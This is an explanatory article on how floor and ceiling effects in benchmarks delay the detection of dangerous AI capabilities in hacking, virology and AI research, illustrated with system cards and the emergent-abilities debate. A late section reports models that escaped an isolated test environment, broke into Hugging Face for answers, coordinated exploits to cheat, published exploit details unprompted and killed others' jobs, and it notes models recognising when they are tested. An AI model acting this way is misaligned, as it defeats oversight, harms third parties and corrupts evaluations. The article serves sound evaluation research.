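# Floor effects, ceiling effects and the late detection of dangerous AI capabilities

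## How a test loses sight of progress near zero and near full marks

AI developers learn what their models can do largely by giving them benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test that lets people compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a benchmark as one or more sets of test data and a metric that reduces the results to a number. Each question or task is called an item. Some items are multiple-choice questions. In others, the model uses software tools to do a whole job, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice computer system, and a program marks the result as pass or fail. The usual metric is the success rate, the share of items that the model gets right.

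Since 2023 several developers have published safety frameworks, documents that say how they will test for and respond to severe risks, mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can carry out AI research by itself. Most frameworks centre on dangerous-capability thresholds, levels of ability, named in advance, at which the developer has promised to add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such a promise an if-then commitment. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, then the developer tightens security and monitors use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. The company will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Two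 smaller frameworks, from xAI and Magic, define their thresholds as benchmark scores. More often the developer describes the ability in words and treats test results as evidence of whether a model has it, as the evaluation group METR documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Developers try to detect a dangerous ability before a model fully has it, because safeguards take time to build and check. If they discover it later, customers may already be using the model, and nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) are public. Google DeepMind (2024) promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached a threshold. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds alert thresholds, which should be triggered if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google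 calls the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer, and says it may test more often or move the alert if models start to improve too fast for that buffer.

A buffer is a distance on some scale of ability, and it is useful only if the tests register movement across it. Lead time is the time between the first dependable signal and the crossing of the threshold. Late detection means learning that a model is near or past a threshold too late to prepare for it. One cause is a test that is too hard or too easy to show any movement.

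### Floors, ceilings and their origin in human testing

A floor effect occurs when scores bunch at or near zero, hiding real differences between models. A ceiling effect, which AI researchers usually call saturation, is the same problem near full marks. The test's dynamic range is the span of ability between these two extremes, where scores distinguish weaker models from stronger ones.

The terms "floor effect" and "ceiling effect" come from the testing of people. Most IQ tests do not go below 40, so they poorly measure the people whose intellectual disability they help to diagnose. Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, cite an earlier study of 217 children with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, in which 94% of the boys got the lowest possible score in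 arithmetic. They also describe a ten-year-old who earns 10 raw points on a reasoning subtest where children of that age average 24.31, with a standard deviation of 3.37. The child is 4.25 standard deviations below the mean, but the published scale stops at three, so the child receives the same score as anyone else three or more standard deviations below the mean. The floor in this case comes from the scoring, and Sansone and colleagues could get around it by using the raw points. That would not work for a child who failed every item, because a raw score of zero does not show how far the child's ability falls below the easiest items.

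Floor effects do the most harm to anyone trying to track change. *Executive Function in Fragile X Syndrome*, a review of studies on planning and self-control, notes that a wide range of low raw scores converts to the same lowest standard score, so a patient can improve under treatment while the reported score does not change. A developer who monitors successive models for signs of danger is in a very similar position.

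To avoid a ceiling effect, American talent searches of the 1970s gave seventh-graders the SAT, a test for high-school students. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* gives the reason as "measurement headroom", because an easier test would have put all the exceptional children together at the top. Even a few perfect scores can weaken correlations. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, fewer than about 5% of ninth-graders got full marks on any of the ability tests, but the study still reports that these scores made its correlations too low.

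### The curve from ability to success

Why do differences vanish at the ends? Suppose that one number, θ, stands for a model's ability and another, b, for the difficulty of a task on the same scale. A model far below the task almost never succeeds. A model far above it almost always does. In between, the chance of success climbs steeply, and the whole relation has the shape of a stretched S. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

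p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Read backwards, it becomes a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the log-odds, or logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50%, −2.2 at 10%, −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%. Rates above 50% give the same values with the sign reversed, so 90% gives 2.2. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no floor or ceiling. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

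The logistic curve is a convenient assumption. Other S-shaped curves often fit test data about as well and would space the units a little differently. Statisticians use the logistic curve in item response theory, where they estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. Another approach replaces the abstract difficulty b with the time a skilled person needs for the task.

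A hypothetical test has 50 equally hard tasks. Eight successive models attempt each task once, and their ability rises by one unit of log-odds from each model to the next.

| Model | Log-odds | True success rate | Expected successes in 50 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 0.09% | 0.05 | 4% |
| 2 | −6 | 0.25% | 0.12 | 12% |
| 3 | −5 | 0.67% | 0.33 | 28% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.9 | 60% |
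| 5 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 6 | −2 | 12% | 6 | over 99% |
| 7 | −1 | 27% | 13 | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |

The odds of success grow twentyfold between the first model and the fourth, yet there is a 60% chance that the first three models all score exactly zero and a 24% chance that all four do. The next four models score about 2, 6, 13 and 25. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that a long period without progress ended in a sudden leap, although ability rose at the same pace throughout.

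The steady rise is an assumption of the example, so the table does not prove that leaps in real test scores are illusions. A model family that stayed at −7 for years and then jumped to −2 in one generation would produce much the same record of zeros followed by about six. A developer could not tell these two histories apart from the scores, but would want to react to them quite differently.

### What a score of zero leaves open

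A model that fails all 50 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, by the usual 95% standard. If its true rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50, which drops to 5% when p is 5.8%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper bound as 3/N for N attempts with no successes. In log-odds the bound is −2.8, so a score of zero does not rule out any of the first five models in the table, including one that is three steps short of solving half the tasks.

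The error bars that researchers most often report with a score hide this. The usual standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed rate and N is the number of items, so an observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that the resulting interval shrinks near 0 and 1, "incorrectly suggesting certainty", and they show it shrinking to zero width on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, the CLT of their title, which needs a large sample. They also simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks with known true success rates. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did so less often.

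They recommend Wilson intervals, a method from 1927, or simple Bayesian intervals. Both work well on small tests and take a line or two of code. For zero successes in 50, both give an upper limit of about 7%, slightly above the 5.8% because these intervals allow for error on both sides.

A developer needs about 300 attempts without a single success to exclude a success rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to exclude 0.1%. These figures assume that the results are independent, which is optimistic. If the 50 tasks were five families of ten near-copies that a model either solves or fails together, the developer would have only five independent results, and zero successes would be consistent with a success rate as high as 45%.

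### Why the middle of the curve is worth so much more

The standard error above seems at first to favour the extremes. With 50 items it is 7 percentage points at a success rate of 50% and only 1.4 points at 1%. But percentage points are the wrong unit for anyone who cares about ability, because the curve flattens out at the ends even faster than the error bar shrinks. Near a success rate p, one unit of log-odds moves the score by roughly p(1 − p). That is 25 points in the middle and a single point at 1%. Dividing the error in the score by the slope of the curve gives the error in the estimate of ability:

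1 / √(N × p(1 − p))

For 50 items, the standard error is 0.28 units at a success rate of 50% and 1.4 units at 1%. The quantity under the root, N × p(1 − p), is the test information when all items are equally hard. It is largest at a success rate of 50%, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 1% or 99%, p(1 − p) is 0.0099, so a test needs about 25 times as many items to reach the same precision. A standard error of half a unit requires 16 items at 50% and about 400 at 1%. For the first model in the table, at 0.09%, it would require about 4,400.

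Adding equally hard items is an inefficient way to widen a test's range. If a model counts as measurable when the error in its estimated ability is at most one unit, then 50 such items cover log-odds of success from about −3.9 to 3.9, and 500 cover −6.2 to 6.2. Ten times as many items add only 2.3 units at each end. Adding easier items is much more effective for weak models. A model with a 0.09% chance of solving each original item has a 4.7% chance on an item four units easier. That one item carries as much information about the model as 50 of the originals, provided that it draws on the same ability. Whether easier tasks do draw on the same ability is disputed.

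*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error formula to measure saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error, then converted the result into an index that approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60, which they class as high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with more items tended to have lower values, as one would expect, since more items reduce the standard error. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, although only four of the benchmarks were private.

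The figure of 29 depends a good deal on a modelling choice. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues count a test of N items as if it had only √N. Take a benchmark of 400 items where the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88%. Under their default the index is 0.84, which is high saturation, but with all 400 items counted it is 0.03, which is low. The ranking of the benchmarks seems trustworthy, since it stayed largely intact when they changed this setting in their own checks, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes.

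The index also does not account for how high the scores are, so five models tied at 4% can get the same value as five models tied at 96%. Akhtar and colleagues reserve "saturation" for ties near the ceiling and call other ties "stagnation". They warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a sign that models have mastered the task. They admit that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice, because few benchmarks come with a reliable estimate of their ceiling.

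### Floors above zero and ceilings below 100%

That estimate is missing partly because the real limits of a test are rarely 0 and 100. Guessing raises the floor. In the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, which Sansone and colleagues used to cross-check IQ scores, the examinee picks which of four pictures matches a spoken word. A person who knows none of the words will still get about 25% by guessing, and so will a model that knows none of the answers on a benchmark with four options per question.

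Guessing raises a test's floor and also makes scores near the floor noisier. Suppose the 50 tasks in the example were four-option questions, and that a model guesses whenever it does not know the answer. The first five models would then have true success rates of 25.1%, 25.2%, 25.5%, 26.3% and 28.6%. Luck alone moves a 50-question score by about 6 percentage points either way, so all five would look alike, and the sixth, at 34%, would only just begin to stand out. One right answer would not be evidence of ability, as one success is on the pass-or-fail version, where a model cannot produce a working cyberattack by guessing among options.

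Faulty items lower a test's ceiling. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, in which a program checks whether the model's solution works. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models frequently fail have tests that reject correct solutions. If, say, 50 of the 500 tasks were broken this way, a flawless model would score 90%. A model at 89% would be one percentage point below the highest achievable score, but a reader of the leaderboard would conclude that it still fails one task in nine. Such an error is risky in a test of dangerous capabilities because it makes the model look weaker than it is.

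Broken items also cause trouble near the floor, where nobody can tell them from hard ones. A task that no model has solved may be too hard for current models, or it may be impossible. A human expert can show that it is possible by completing it, though this adds some expense.

### What each failure conceals

Whether a developer should worry about floor or ceiling effects depends on where the threshold lies relative to the test's range. If the items are at least as hard as the dangerous task, models approaching the threshold score close to zero, and a floor effect hides their progress. If the items are much easier, models reach full marks early, and a ceiling effect hides whether they have passed the threshold and by how much.

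Suppose the threshold in the worked example is a 50% success rate, which the eighth model reaches, and a new model arrives every four months. A developer who sounds the alarm at a score of 10% will most likely do so at the sixth model, eight months before the threshold. If the safeguards take a year to prepare, the detection comes too late, even though the developer tested every model and followed its own rule. A test that could detect progress at the third model would have given twenty months' warning.

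A floor effect gives false comfort because a string of zeros looks like evidence of safety, and the natural response is to carry on. A ceiling effect makes it harder for a developer to argue that its model is still below a danger threshold, since a model that solves every item on an easy test might be just short of the threshold or well past it. Developers are sometimes unable to rule out a threshold, though ceiling effects are not necessarily the reason. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers said that new models had set off early warnings, or that further testing might show that the models had crossed a threshold, and that they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

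Such a precaution deals with a model crossing the threshold but not with further progress beyond it. By symmetry with the earlier calculation, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with any true success rate above about 94%, and so with log-odds of 3, 7 or 20. Safeguards that are adequate for a model just over the threshold may fail against one far beyond it, and a developer whose test gives both models full marks cannot see that the safeguards need replacing.

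## What happened to tests of dangerous capability from 2023 to 2026

For a couple of years, developers justified releasing new models by pointing to their low scores on tests of dangerous capability. Lawrence Chan, then a researcher at METR, described the reasoning early in 2025 in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*: if a model cannot score well on a biology quiz, it probably cannot help anyone build a bioweapon. Because this argument treated low scores as reassuring, it was at risk from floor effects.

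Scores then rose, and on one widely used hacking test they went from very low to perfect in eighteen months. But on at least one biology test, two leading models of early 2026 still scored near the middle of the range.

### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of hacking skill. It contains 40 challenges from four capture-the-flag competitions, where teams look for a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve a secret string. It measures a challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Eight models each had one attempt at every challenge. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven (17.5%), and the weakest, Llama 3 70B, solved two.

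Those scores are low but still informative. The floor effect appeared on the harder challenges, where all eight models scored zero because none solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. A developer worried about hacking jobs that take an expert several hours would have learned that no model could do them yet, but not how far off any model was.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that Cybench was "intended to remain relevant for years to come". Scores barely rose at first. According to rounded figures from AI World, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) still scored just above 17%, and scores for the Claude Opus 4 series then rose through the 60s, 70s and 90s. The increases are approximate because testers used different tools, subsets and numbers of attempts. A later chart from Anthropic, which develops Claude, shows Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) solving 89% at the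 first attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) solving 100%. Scores therefore rose from under a fifth to nearly nine tenths in about nine months, and reached the benchmark's ceiling three months later.

Developers publish a system card describing the tests and safeguards for each major model. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic wrote that the model had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later and solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic can run, in all ten attempts at each. In that model's card, Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

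### Two tests in biology

At least one part of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research released in July 2024, remained useful for an even shorter time. By September, Transformer reported, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on finding and fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. The model was still well short of 100%, but it was close to the experts' score, which was the comparison that mattered for safety. OpenAI was using the test in its assessments of biological risk.

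The successor, *LABBench2* (2026), restored some of the lost range. Across all families of tasks, models scored 26% to 46% lower than on the original. Models must give written answers in the new version, and many tasks require them to search for sources or work through files. The added difficulty may not all lie in the biology. A model could fail because it mishandled a file, and a later model could score much higher by handling files better.

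On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by contrast, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%. Both scores are near the middle of the range, where a test is most precise. The VCT has 279 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, 172 of which require images, and its makers left out explicitly hazardous material. Human experts average 22.1%, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives their score on the 107 questions without images as 21.1%.

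However, the VCT cannot rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic treats a score as notable once it matches the experts' average, which is low in the test's range, and its models passed that threshold long ago. Nobody has established which higher score would indicate the next level of danger, and widening the test's range would not solve that problem.

### Two models on seven tests

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview appeared two months apart, and Anthropic ran many of the same tests on both. It released Opus 4.6 to the public but restricted Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's hacking skill, to partners who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

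| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym: reproducing 1,507 known software flaws | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: turning browser crashes into attacks | 15.2% | 84% |
| VCT | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| Two long virology tasks | 79% and 91% | 81% and 94% |
| Virology protocol trial: mean critical errors out of 18 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34-fold | 52-fold |

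Cybench gave the same score to a model on general release and to one that its developer held back. The long virology tasks are also near their ceiling. If Anthropic ran all 279 questions of the VCT, the gain on that test is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. The protocol trial measures how well people do with a model's help. Biologists with doctorates wrote instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted mistakes that would have ruined the procedure. Each group had only 10 to 12 people, but nobody got close to zero errors, so the trial can still measure improvement.

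The most dramatic result, on Firefox, comes from *Overview*, an online digest of the Mythos Preview card. Each model got 250 tries at turning a crash in an old version of the browser into control of the program, with half credit for partial control. In earlier work with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred tries. Anthropic notes that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, so the 250 tries are far from independent. Mythos Preview still did better than the other models when Anthropic removed those bugs.

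The Firefox figures suggest that a harder test than Cybench would not have given warning either. If Anthropic had been running the Firefox test all along and scoring it pass or fail, Opus 4.6 would have scored near the floor, giving little warning before the next model scored far up the scale. Cybench was too easy for both models. CyberGym could measure both, and the odds of success on it grew only 2.4-fold. It is hard to say which of these increases best reflects the growth in danger, because the tests measure different skills.

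### What took the place of the tests

Anthropic's framework set a formal threshold for AI research but none for hacking. Under the version in force when Opus 4.6 came out, a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company would need the stronger safeguards of AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4). Anthropic had a set of automated research tasks meant to show that a model fell short of this threshold. *The Memo* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of those tasks "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy".

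So Anthropic surveyed its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought that Opus 4.6 could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Anthropic combined these answers with its own impressions of how the model handled long, complicated work, and concluded that the model was below the threshold. METR's external review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that this determination rests primarily on the answers of those 16 people. Staff estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests how imprecise such surveys are.

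For Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so. It based its conclusion mainly on daily experience with the model. Staff kept seeing failures that a good researcher would avoid. In one case, a user caught four factual errors in a technical tutorial and still found mistakes after asking the model to check its facts. Anthropic conceded that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results".

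In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic stopped reporting research tasks scored between 0 and 1, because recent models all did about equally well on them. It kept the tasks with open-ended scores, such as how many times faster a model can make a training program run. That speedup rose from 17-fold for Opus 4.5 to 34-fold and then 52-fold, so it still separated the models. But Anthropic had equated anything above 4-fold with four to eight hours of expert work, and all three models were far past that. The score therefore could not show that a model was short of the threshold, even though it had no ceiling.

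Anthropic's other response was to act as if the threshold might be near. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one, to the standard that the higher level would require, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment. It wrote that it was hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview passed the threshold for help with known biological weapons, and it applied filters and access controls anyway. Version 3 of its framework, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

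*Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the earlier card, harshly criticizes the survey and describes the process as "relying on vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". It also agrees that the release was right, and rates every other developer's system as worse. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. People who work with a model all day may well judge it correctly, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and outsiders cannot check their judgment.

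Later system cards rely on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the most capable one the company had already assessed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, two months later, makes the same case with Claude Fable 5 as the reference. This avoids the question of where the threshold lies, but it needs tests on which the two models could have scored differently, because a tie at full marks would not show that they are equally capable. The cyber tests listed in the summary of a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are newer and harder, and include the Firefox test.

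All of these documents come from one company, so they show how a developer's tests can stop being able to rule out dangerous capabilities, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

### Saturation across 60 general benchmarks

A broader count exists for ordinary benchmarks. Of the 29 out of 60 that Akhtar and colleagues rated as highly or very highly saturated, 14 were in the top class. If R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by its standard error, their index is

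S = e^(−R²)

"High" begins at an index of 0.7, where the gap is about 0.6 standard errors, and "very high" begins at 0.9, where the gap is about a third of a standard error. Both thresholds are strict, because by the usual 95% test, which Akhtar and colleagues also describe, a gap of up to 1.96 standard errors is too small to tell two models apart, and a gap of 1.96 gives an index of only 0.02. A benchmark in their "low" class can therefore fail to separate its top five models. However, they also reduce the count of each test's items, which raises the index, so 29 is only a rough indication that the problem is common.

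Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend with age is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Benchmarks that required written answers were no less likely to be saturated than multiple-choice ones, which is a little discouraging for successors such as *LABBench2*. Benchmarks written by experts were less likely to be saturated than others of similar age.

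The sample contains text-only benchmarks, most of which developers cite often in their reports, and few were designed to test dangerous capability. These benchmarks may saturate faster than danger tests because companies compete on them, but the two kinds seem to last about equally long. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion among staff at the research group Epoch AI, one participant estimates that most benchmarks stay useful for months and the very best for a year or two. Cybench lasted eighteen months, which would place it among the good ones.

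### Running out of upper bounds

A developer who says that a model is safe because it lacks an ability is claiming an upper bound on how capable the model is. Only a test that the model fails can support that claim. Chan pointed out in 2025 that models were reaching the top of new benchmarks ever faster. If that continues, evaluators will run out of benchmarks that can set an upper bound, since the newest models will pass each one soon after it appears, or even before its makers have finished it. By early 2026, models had nearly exhausted METR's suite of long tasks. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI, predicted in the same article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His prediction was about right for hacking and AI research at Anthropic.

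Harder tests are a partial solution, and several groups built them in 2026, but they are expensive and slow to make. If evaluators want 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and want two people to complete each one to establish its difficulty, they need 3,200 hours of specialist work before any model tries a task.

Hacking tests have an extra expense. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp says a harder version of a popular benchmark would require models to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. His team would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where, he says, the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so the flaws alone would cost $2 million to $4 million for a test with as many challenges as Cybench.

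It might not last, either. The security company Armadin reported that its AI agents, with extra training and human expertise, surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Its co-founder David Slater says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that by late 2025 he considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater wants tests that resemble real company networks and record how much effort an attack takes. Effort scores would at least keep changing after AI agents began to succeed routinely.

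Chan's argument is strongest for fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The virology protocol trial still yielded an upper bound in April 2026, because participants with Mythos Preview made more than twice the number of critical errors that Anthropic had set as notable. But such trials are slow. Anthropic gave participants up to three days and also had to recruit them and grade their work, while the testers Axios interviewed sometimes had only days to examine a model from start to finish.

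### When the scale was not to blame

Developers also detect dangerous capabilities late for reasons that have little to do with floor or ceiling effects. A better scale would not have helped in some of the most serious cases of 2026.

A model can score zero on a good test because its tools are weak. In the original Cybench experiments, each model could take 15 actions per challenge and saw only its last three exchanges. A person with those limits would struggle on a problem that takes a team several hours, so the set-up was part of the reason that models stopped at the 11-minute mark. Zhang and colleagues also tried other tools on the two leading models, with three attempts per challenge. GPT-4o's score ranged from 10% to 17.5% depending on the tools, but neither model got past the 11-minute mark without hints. The models were probably weak, though the original set-up made them look weaker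 than they were.

A clearer case is one of Anthropic's research tasks, in which the model makes a piece of low-level code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software around it and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version. Although the score had no upper limit, the standard measurement captured less than half of the speedup the model could achieve. Anthropic also found that a bug had restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could handle, though it says this did not change its conclusions. It also found that its graders had marked some correct Cybench solutions as wrong.

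Testing can also come too late in a model's life. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review. This was about three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6 and well before the new model's system card. During internal use and testing, early versions posted details of an exploit on public websites without being asked, and shut down other people's evaluation jobs despite a warning to be careful. Anthropic writes that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed them. Its automated tests of behaviour could not imitate the long sessions on networked computers where these incidents happened, so detecting them would have required a new test rather than a wider spread of scores on the existing ones.

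Outside testers have even less time. They told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and often share a single connection with a usage cap. Chan attributes this to access being voluntary, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. He adds that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, in which case even a mid-range score may be misleading.

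In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get answers to the test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that there had been signs weeks earlier. Models in training, which OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks, used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed because this caused an outage, not because of a benchmark result. It patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the models rebuilt their channel within days.

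The ceiling on Cybench, by contrast, did deprive Anthropic of a way to anticipate the next jump in capability, and Anthropic said so in February, before the jump. The company then discovered Mythos Preview's abilities by testing the model on real software. This was early enough to withhold the model from the public, but after Anthropic's own staff had started using it.

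## The view that finer scoring shows growth early

In the worked example of eight models, ability rose at a constant pace while scores stayed at zero and then rose sharply. Supporters of finer scoring think that many real leaps look sudden for the same reason. They think evaluators could see an ability growing long before any model had it in full if they gave credit for part of a task, or repeated a task often enough to catch a rare success. This view developed during a debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger.

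### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. They measured size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then the score jumped at 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump, but only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and concluded that nobody could have predicted them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. They warned that risks such as deception and help with harmful content might emerge in the same way.

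One of their cases shows how a score at the floor can mislead people. Word in Context is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, its developers suspected the design of the network and suggested training a different kind. Google later got above chance with the same general design by increasing the size to 540 billion parameters. Nobody could have told from the chance-level scores whether the problem was the network's design or its size.

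Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let p be the chance that it gets one token right. Exact-match scoring counts an answer of L tokens only if every token is right, so the score is about p^L. Token edit distance is the number of tokens to change, add or delete to correct the answer, which is about L(1 − p). If p rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a five-token answer, the exact-match score goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%, while the edit distance falls evenly from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

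The formula treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, so they checked it on real outputs. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition to four GPT-3 models of between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The longer answers produced the familiar jump under exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly with model size under token edit distance. They then generated many more problems and found that, even under exact match, the smallest model was right more often than chance. The progress had been hidden because exact match pushed the small models' scores towards zero and the test had too few problems to distinguish a very small success rate from none.

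Schaeffer and colleagues went through published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, for models that they could not query. Over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed there by hand appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model gives the right option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. The 92% is a little hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics.

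They also produced sudden jumps in image tasks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress a picture and rebuild it, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a cut-off they chose, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once. They got the same effect by requiring a network to label several images in a row correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. If a model's performance is a continuous score Z and the benchmark reports only the chance that Z exceeds some threshold, a smooth change in Z can look like a sudden jump.

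Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that exact-match marking might make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. For six BIG-Bench tasks they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability, and the loss improved even among small models with flat scores. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for. They also could not use the loss curves to predict the model size at which a score would start to rise sharply.

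Other researchers have since found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two large multiple-choice exams, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. Both measures started to improve only after the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points, scoring each by its loss on its worst token. Although this score is continuous, the models' results fell into clusters instead of spreading out evenly.

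*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides the total rise in a score by the size of a typical step. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is only 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump. This objection weakens the formula-based search but not the 92% figure, which is based on Wei's own list.

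*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some jumps are illusions, and their evidence is strong for arithmetic. Where a continuous measure shows the same bend as the pass-or-fail score, the scoring rule cannot be the cause of the bend, and finer scoring would not have given a much earlier warning.

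### A task of thirty steps

Many dangerous tasks take a long series of steps, so the argument about tokens applies to them with steps in place of tokens. Suppose that a task has 30 steps, that a model must get all of them right, and that it has the same independent chance p at each. Its chance of complete success is p^30. The average number of steps that it finishes before its first failure is

p + p² + … + p^30 = p(1 − p^30) / (1 − p)

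| Reliability per step | Complete success | Expected complete successes in 50 runs | Average steps before first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.06 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4% | 2 | 8.6 |
| 95% | 21% | 11 | 14.9 |
| 99% | 74% | 37 | 25.8 |

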